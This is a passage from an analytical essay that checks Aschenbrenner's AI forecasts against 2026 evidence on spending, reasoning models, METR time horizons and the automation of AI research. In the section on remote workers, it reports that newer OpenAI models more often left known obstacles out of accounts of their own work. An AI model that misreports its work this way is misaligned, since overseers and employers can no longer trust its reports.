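OpenAI's results support the defense less well. It lost $10.9 billion from operations in a quarter when it took in $10 billion. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, about eleven years of revenue at October's rate, and $70.7 billion of that falls due by September 2027. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing fast, and its growth has begun to slow, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

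The objection doesn't affect the grade for investment in 2026, because Aschenbrenner forecast how much companies would spend and they spent that much. It matters more for 2028, since a boom that depends on lenders can end even while the technology is meeting expectations. It also makes the spending weaker evidence about AGI. Revenue is better evidence, but it shows only that customers find today's models worth the price, which could be true even if AGI were decades away.

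### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | Vindicated, and probably exceeded | Fourth-quarter spending far below company guidance |
| Above $1 trillion in 2027 | Pending; on trend | The largest buyers hold 2027 spending at this year's level |
| About $2 trillion in 2028 | Pending; needs another doubling | A credit squeeze, or cuts to orders for 2028 |
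| About $8 trillion in 2030 | Pending; unlikely without AGI | Investment of $4 trillion in 2029 |
| OpenAI at a $10 billion run rate by early 2025 | Contradicted, by a few months | A dated company figure from before April 2025 |
| AI revenue doubles every six months | Vindicated, with OpenAI about three months late | Both laboratories take a year or more over the next doubling |
| A big technology company at a $100 billion AI run rate by mid-2026 | Contradicted on the public evidence | Google or Microsoft discloses more than $25 billion of AI revenue for that spring quarter |
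| The same by "~2026" | Pending until 31 December; unlikely for big technology companies, about even for Anthropic | Year-end figures |
| $100 billion or more in annual AI revenue for big technology companies by 2025/2026 | Not checkable; unlikely | Separate reporting of AI revenue |
| A third of Office subscribers pay $100 a month | Contradicted, though he offered it as an illustration | Microsoft reports add-on sales near $140 billion a year |
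| A bond sale of several hundred billion dollars | Pending; depends on the $100 billion milestone | One company sells $200 billion or more of bonds at once |
| A $10 trillion company | Pending; depends on the same milestone | No company gets there within a few years of the milestone |

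## Reasoning models and agents

Aschenbrenner expected models to work through problems before answering and to carry out tasks on a computer. They did little of either when he wrote, and customers now pay for models that do both. His compute forecast depended on models learning to work through problems, because the laboratories were running out of text to train on.

### The data wall

Developers measure pre-training text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, held over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates cut that to about 30 trillion. He concludes that Llama 3 already used "basically all the data", though by his own figures it used about half of the deduplicated text.

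People in the field call this shortage the data wall. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with 100 times Llama 3's compute would need ten times its text, or 150 trillion tokens. That is five times what the web contains after deduplication. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but research he cites found that repetition adds almost nothing after about 16 passes.

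Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to get past the data wall with some mix of synthetic data (text that models write for training), self-play and reinforcement learning. He compared pre-training to skimming a mathematics textbook once at great speed, whereas a student reads a few pages, tries the exercises, fails, and tries again until the idea makes sense. He also cited AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. It first imitated expert games, then played millions of games against itself and became better than any human. He thought language models needed an equivalent of that second step.

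### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, three months after the essays appeared. It disclosed little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published that January, and the core of it takes four steps:

1. Developers start with a pre-trained model and collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding problems with tests.
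2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, with its reasoning written out.
3. The program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem, and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

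If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only 1 succeeds, that attempt gets +3.9. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt gets the same score, so developers need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek first tried this without giving the model any worked examples. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it started rechecking its own steps. DeepSeek added worked examples for the version it released, partly because the experimental model's answers mixed languages and were hard to read.

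Aschenbrenner guessed that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search for solutions. He was right about both the method and the amount. By DeepSeek's figures, this training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for the base model. By October 2025, all major general-purpose models used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025).

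*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with predicting a category of model that didn't yet exist. That is a little generous, since his essay reports rumors that all the labs were already betting heavily on such methods. But he published the prediction when many people expected progress to stall, and he explained why the methods should work.

The amount of reinforcement learning is no longer small. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of spending on compute.

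Reinforcement learning has let the laboratories keep improving their models despite the "data wall", the still-limited supply of text for training. Bengio and colleagues report that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, so a shortage of text mattered less. Nesov still expects text to limit the models of 2028. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, as it could with AlphaGo's wins and losses. No program can reliably check whether a model has chosen a good research topic.

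### What a million tokens buys

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer by using more test-time compute, the compute a model spends while answering. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens. He converted tokens into working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens | Equivalent human work | Test-time compute |
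|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | ChatGPT in 2024 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | +1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | +2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | +3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | +4 OOMs |

On these assumptions, a workweek is 240,000 tokens, and a million tokens is a little over four weeks of work. He used a 2021 study of the board game Hex to estimate how much the extra thinking would help. In that study, 1.2 OOMs more compute during play improved a program as much as 1 OOM more in training. By that ratio, four OOMs of extra thinking would help roughly as much as three OOMs of pre-training.

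Models now produce tokens in these quantities, but they do far less human work per token than his table implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. At GPT-4's launch price of $60 per million output tokens, that would buy 40 million tokens, which his table equates to more than three years of one person's thinking. No researcher gets that much work from agents in a day. Current prices differ from GPT-4's, and agents spend many tokens rereading files and retrying failed steps, but the gap is far too wide for price alone to explain.

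The table also fails in the opposite direction. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out any reasoning. It still succeeded about half the time on tasks that probably take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models wouldn't pass 7 minutes until around 2028. Astra evidently does a lot of work inside each token, which the table leaves out because it counts only written reasoning.

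### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the task directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

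chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 (full version) | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
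| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | measured by May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a workweek |

The figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 come from the revised task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. Those for o1, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Astra figure comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from a report in The Information on METR's update of 20 November.

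METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal puts the doubling time in the latest update at 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons* reported the same rate at the start of 2026 and predicted a slowdown, which hasn't appeared yet.

Aschenbrenner's scale and METR's both happen to put GPT-4 at a few minutes, but his measures how much the model thinks, while METR's measures how long a person would need to do the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 16 hours.

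METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until this autumn. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so any higher figure is an extrapolation. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR added much longer tasks, but the problem remains, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

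METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any individual horizon on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and finds that the doubling time changes by no more than 10%. The horizons can be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times are consistently too long or too short.

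*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range, so the chart overstates the progress of the first reasoning models and understates that of their successors.

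### Half the time is not often enough

An employer would hardly keep a worker who failed half of their assignments. METR also reports an 80% horizon, and setting the chance of success to 80% in the curve gives

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview as 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50% figure. If it is exactly a quarter, β is 1 and the same curve implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, so the 10-minute figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

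Failures are less of a problem if users know which tasks will fail. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks it always completes could delegate those with some confidence.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, because a program can score them, they come with full instructions, and they don't require negotiating with colleagues. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a small and biased sample. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't do clean tasks can't do messy ones. But METR itself found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

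Records of real work show the same gap. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Fitting the curve above to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam, who adjusts for unclear instructions and broken tools, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 to 41 times higher than his estimates.

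Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and would finish sooner, by as much as a factor of ten according to an estimate Naam cites. The researchers also choose which tasks to give the models, and they may pick harder ones as the models improve. Even a factor of ten would account for only part of the 33-fold difference.

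### Exams and the second jump

GPQA is a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. When Aschenbrenner wrote, Claude 3 Opus got about 60% right by majority vote over 32 attempts, while PhDs in the relevant field got about 80%. He expected the test to fall "in the next generation or two". Bengio and colleagues put the leading models at about 75% in December 2024 and 85% in October 2025, so models passed the PhDs within 16 months of the essays. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra.

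More broadly, he predicted that models would beat PhDs at raw problem-solving by "2025/2026 or so". FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, is a harder test of this prediction. The best models solved about 10% at the start of 2025 and 25% that October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of a corrected version. If "raw" problem-solving means solving problems with definite answers, his prediction came true on time.

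Aschenbrenner would be wrong if the claim covered everything a PhD does. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has had the least feedback to learn from in tasks like these.

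Aschenbrenner's central forecast was a second jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmarks into one score, puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, a rise of 41 points. Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so a 41-point rise would be about eight doublings.

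The index can't show whether that matches the first jump, because GPT-2 can't be placed meaningfully on the same scale. GPT-2 would have scored no better than chance on nearly every test that separates today's models. Ten points also may not mean the same gain in ability at 120 as at 160.

METR's trend goes back to 2019, which allows a rough comparison between the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the progress since. At one doubling every seven months, there were seven doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4. There were eight between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Mythos Preview, at 16 hours. By that measure, a second jump had happened by the spring of 2026, well ahead of Aschenbrenner's deadline, although Fithian's result is a reason not to treat the doublings as equal. *How did Leopold do?* found in March that the "shocking leap" had not felt as he described, despite the benchmark results. Both can be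 true, because a test score can rise steeply while people's daily experience of a model changes much less.

### The remote worker, part by part

In 2024, Aschenbrenner listed several limits that models had to overcome to become drop-in remote workers. They had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, mostly answered without reasoning first, could handle only short exchanges, and had no information about the user's company. Reasoning models have dealt with the lack of reasoning before answering, but results on the other four limits have been mixed.

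**Using a computer.** Aschenbrenner expected models to join video calls, send messages and use ordinary apps "like a human would". OpenAI says Astra can fill in forms, update customer records and test software on screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He was right that models would learn to operate a computer. The score is weaker evidence that they can work unsupervised, especially if the benchmark gives credit for partly finished tasks. If a model completed only part of a tax return, a person would still have to find any errors and finish it.

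**Memory and onboarding.** Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 was like a smart new hire five minutes into the job. He thought a very long context (the text a model can read at once) might be enough to bring it up to speed on a company's documents and conversations. But he also noted that people turn what they have just read into a lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent way to move it from their context into their weights. METR says its horizons describe someone with little or no background in the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. A model with a workweek horizon can therefore do excellent work in its first week, but the horizon doesn't show how well it would do in its second month, which no public benchmark tests well.

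**Weeks of independent work.** If METR's 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's 4 hours, it will reach about 128 hours by the end of 2027, a little over three workweeks. Aschenbrenner's prediction would then be on schedule. If the 80% horizon for OpenAI's real work doubles equally fast from 16 minutes, it will reach only about 3 hours, and the 50% horizon will reach about 25 hours. Naam finds that real-work horizons have grown more slowly than METR's, so these real-work forecasts may be too high.

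More thinking time doesn't reliably close the gap. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 each. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and were more cost-effective than people at budgets up to $3,300 but less so above that. METR calls its human cost figure very uncertain, but the results count against Aschenbrenner's hope that a model could turn months of thinking into months of progress.

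Aschenbrenner expected models to write "codebases with millions of lines of code from scratch" very soon. In OpenAI's breakdown, its agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run models for customers. Agents can produce a million lines of code far more easily than a million lines a company would deploy.

A remote worker also has to report honestly. In its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Zvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. An employer who can't trust an agent's account of what went wrong must check the work, and for long tasks the checking can take up much of the time the agent saved.

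### Will the value arrive all at once?

Aschenbrenner expected that companies would adopt AI slowly and that its value would then jump. Models short of a drop-in worker would need "tons of schlep", the tedious work of changing procedures and building software around them. He thought this work might take longer than the technical progress. The drop-in worker would need little integration, so its value would arrive abruptly, which he compared to a sonic boom.

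Aschenbrenner's prediction that companies would be slow to integrate AI has largely held up. *How did Leopold do?* says companies' struggles with integration match it. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record on METR's chart wouldn't by itself persuade American firms to hand over control to AI.

However, slow adoption supports Aschenbrenner's account only if companies are slow to use tools that already work. The tools may instead still fail too often, in which case waiting is sensible. The 16-minute horizon on real work favors this second explanation. Agent use at OpenAI offers some evidence for the first, because its staff have the best tools, strong technical skills and every reason to use them. In October the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers spent at least $23,000 a day on agents, nearly ten times the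 median. Some of that gap reflects different jobs, but much of it probably reflects habits and skills that take time to spread. If they spread slowly even at OpenAI, they will spread more slowly at companies without its advantages, such as insurers.

The same Russian article describes a survey of 101 of OpenAI's research staff, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means a team of six with agents would get as much done as a team of ten without them, making each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, so the true figure could easily be lower. They also work with agents all day, so the survey shows little about the average office.

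Nothing like a sonic boom has happened yet. Aschenbrenner wrote that the economic value of models would grow tenfold "every year or two", and OpenAI's revenue has kept to that pace, growing at a rate that would multiply it by ten in about 22 months. But that growth has followed a fairly steady curve, and a boom would appear as a sharp break above it. He expected the break to come with the drop-in worker, so the lack of a break so far doesn't count against him. If revenue keeps climbing steadily while agents gradually take over longer tasks, he will have been right about the size of the change but wrong that it would be sudden.

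### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratories get past the data wall | Vindicated where programs can check the answers | Progress stalls because pre-training text runs out |
| A small amount of reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length | Vindicated, though the amount is no longer small | – |
| Models turn millions of tokens into months' worth of work | Pending; far behind on real work | An 80% horizon of several weeks on ordinary projects |
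| GPQA falls within a generation or two | Vindicated | – |
| Models beat PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 | Vindicated for problems with definite answers | – |
| A second jump as large as GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027 | Not checkable as worded; METR's trend supports it | A scale that measures GPT-2 and current models equally well |
| Models use a computer as a person does | Vindicated as an ability, not yet as a reliable one | Full completion of nearly all tasks without supervision |
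| Models learn a company's work as a new hire does | Pending | A public test of agents over months in one job |
| Drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027 | Pending; unlikely on real-work evidence | OpenAI or Google reports 80% success on tasks that take a week |
| Integration takes longer than the technical progress | Pending; slow adoption fits, but so do unreliable tools | Companies leave agents unused after they become reliable |
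| The value of AI then jumps | Pending; depends on the drop-in worker | Revenue breaks sharply above its present trend |

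## An AI system that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027

Aschenbrenner's argument requires AI to take over AI research by the end of 2027, but not most office jobs, because a system that can do AI research can work on whatever it still does badly. The system has to do the job fully to meet the definition in *Situational Awareness*.

Chapter II explains why he thinks this job is within reach. A researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, writes an experiment to test it, interprets the result and starts again, all on a computer. Some of the field's biggest advances were also very simple. One was to add a layer's input to its output, computing f(x) + x instead of f(x). He adds in a footnote that AI researchers know their own job better than any other, so they will have a good sense of how to train models to do it, and that their employers have a lot to gain if they succeed.

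### Four kinds of automation

Reports that AI is "building itself" can refer to very different amounts of work.

| What the AI does | What people still do | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Decide what to build and review the result | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, May 2026 |
| Completes assigned research tasks | Choose the task, check the answer, often step in | Success on 35% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, October 2026 |
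| Leads a piece of work under supervision | Give a high-level instruction and supervise | 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
| Replaces the researcher | Nothing | None of the work Anthropic measured |

Only the last row meets Aschenbrenner's definition. A laboratory where AI writes all the code and runs every experiment still needs researchers if people have to choose the questions and decide which results to believe.

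### Lines of code and finished tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it is probably a little low because the tracing misses some lines and other software generates some of the rest.

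Lines of code are a poor measure of work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

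Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of labor, because no manager would have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

Claude does best when a person has already set the goal and decided how to score the work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic warns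 against reading it as a speedup of real training. The results are better evidence of how much the models improved in a year on the same test.

OpenAI uses a different measure. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. A person had to step in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, when the agents succeeded on 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% without help. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, about three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.

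### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring the whole job. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that an AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

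AL5 requires the system to find a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no person involved, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no work at that level.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, so Anthropic relied on its own product to rate that product's contribution. The records also omit work that nobody writes down. A researcher who decides to drop a bad idea may save the company a month without leaving any record, so the index probably gives too little weight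 to judgment.

Any list of tasks has a similar problem, because the share of tasks that AI automates doesn't give the share of the work it automates unless we also know how long each task takes and how much depends on it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, for example, divides the work into six categories and over sixty tasks, and Epoch's staff rate how far AI automates each task.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing data come from benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in practice. It proposes tracking, among other measures, the share of research spending that goes to capital, which includes computing. That share should rise if AI replaces staff. At list prices, the $2,400 worth of agents that OpenAI's median researcher uses each day comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, plausibly as much as a well-paid researcher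 earns. However, buying more chips for training also raises a company's capital share, even if AI replaces no one.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research judgment is the part of the job that people still do best, and it is hard to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive path. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

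Beating researchers at moments when they are known to have chosen poorly is an easy test. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. At those two win rates, a model would choose better than researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor.

Another Anthropic experiment gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is how much of the gap they close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers:

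gap closed = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score − weak model's score)

Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. But they worked for a cumulative 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which are two of the harder parts of research.

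Agents do worse when experts, rather than a formula, judge their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and authors may judge work that competes with their own too harshly. But this study is closer to Aschenbrenner's test than any of the laboratories' figures, because it tests whether researchers would accept the work as research.

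Anthropic thinks judgment may matter less than this implies. Breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction, but that wouldn't meet a definition that requires the AI to do the whole job.

### Is the research going faster?

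In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after the company gave it internal data and let it interview staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

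This is the best evidence so far for Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, in which AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level or more. Aschenbrenner was closer than some specialists who made their forecasts much later. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

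Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's public models show a jump at Mythos Preview but otherwise a fairly steady pace, and the acceleration is clear only when METR adds models that Anthropic hasn't released. Part of the case rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale may be uneven. METR reports no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason, but readers have to rely on METR's word about whether the acceleration can continue.

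McCandlish also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### A hundred million researchers

In chapter II, full automation leads to a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. Aschenbrenner gets his 100 million automated researchers from the number of chips he expects in 2027, which is tens of millions of A100-equivalents at about $1 an hour each. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. With 30 million chips, the sum is

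30 million × 33,000 ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

Aschenbrenner assumes a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens would equal an hour of thinking by about 170 million people. He rounds this up to 200 million. He reserves half the chips for experiments.

The chips already exist, though no single company owns them all. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, or about 50 million A100s. The weak step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the conversion from tokens to people, because today's agents do far less work per token than he assumes. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each had done the work of one researcher, the company's progress would presumably have sped up far more than METR found.

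Aschenbrenner expects only a tenfold speedup from a million times as many researchers, because chips for experiments would be the main bottleneck. He thinks the researchers could reach that speedup by testing ideas on small models, avoiding bugs and predicting results without running experiments. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding silly mistakes and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

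Aschenbrenner says perhaps the most compelling objection came from his friend James Bradbury: tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the frontier, presumably because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner answers that few of them worked on language models and that those who did lacked the labs' unpublished knowledge. He also points to rumors that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without pulling ahead. These answers are reasonable, but they don't show that the speedup would be tenfold rather than threefold. In METR's test on training a small language model, the best agents beat people on cost only at small budgets, so current models don't yet have the advantage he describes.

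The second bottleneck is the work that AI can't do. If AI makes a share s of the work instant and leaves the rest unchanged, then

greatest possible speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Automating 70% of the work makes it at most 3.3 times as fast if the rest takes as long as before, and a tenfold pace requires automating 90%. Aschenbrenner allows for this limit. In his slower timetable, automating more than 90% of the work only triples the pace. Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, which would allow a speedup of only 1.35 times, so most of METR's doubling must come from work that people and Claude share. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

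### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Aschenbrenner accepts that each tenfold improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last, and asks whether it takes more or less than ten times as much. He estimates that algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years, while the research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. On these figures, once AI does the research, a 100-fold improvement in algorithms would also supply 100 times as many researchers, which would sustain further progress.

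But this credits all the progress to people. On his own trend, laboratories' compute also grew 100-fold in those four years, and an intelligence explosion in software would have to happen on roughly the chips that already exist. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let research input be

people^a × compute^(1−a)

where a is the weight of people in research. Over the four years, input grew by a + 2(1 − a) = 2 − a OOMs and produced 2 OOMs of progress. With the chips fixed, each new OOM of progress adds one OOM of automated researchers, which raises input by only a OOMs. The next round of progress is then

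2a ÷ (2 − a) OOMs

The process sustains itself only if this is more than 1, which requires a to be above two-thirds. If people and compute matter equally, each round is two-thirds the size of the one before and the explosion eventually stops. Aschenbrenner replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. But they had the same effect during the four years he measures, and counting it in both periods leaves the threshold at two-thirds.

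Anthropic's figures give a very rough estimate of one-half for a, if researchers produce four times as much and the company's pace doubles. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 in place of the doubling, a could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The fourfold figure is also self-reported, so the evidence can't settle the question.

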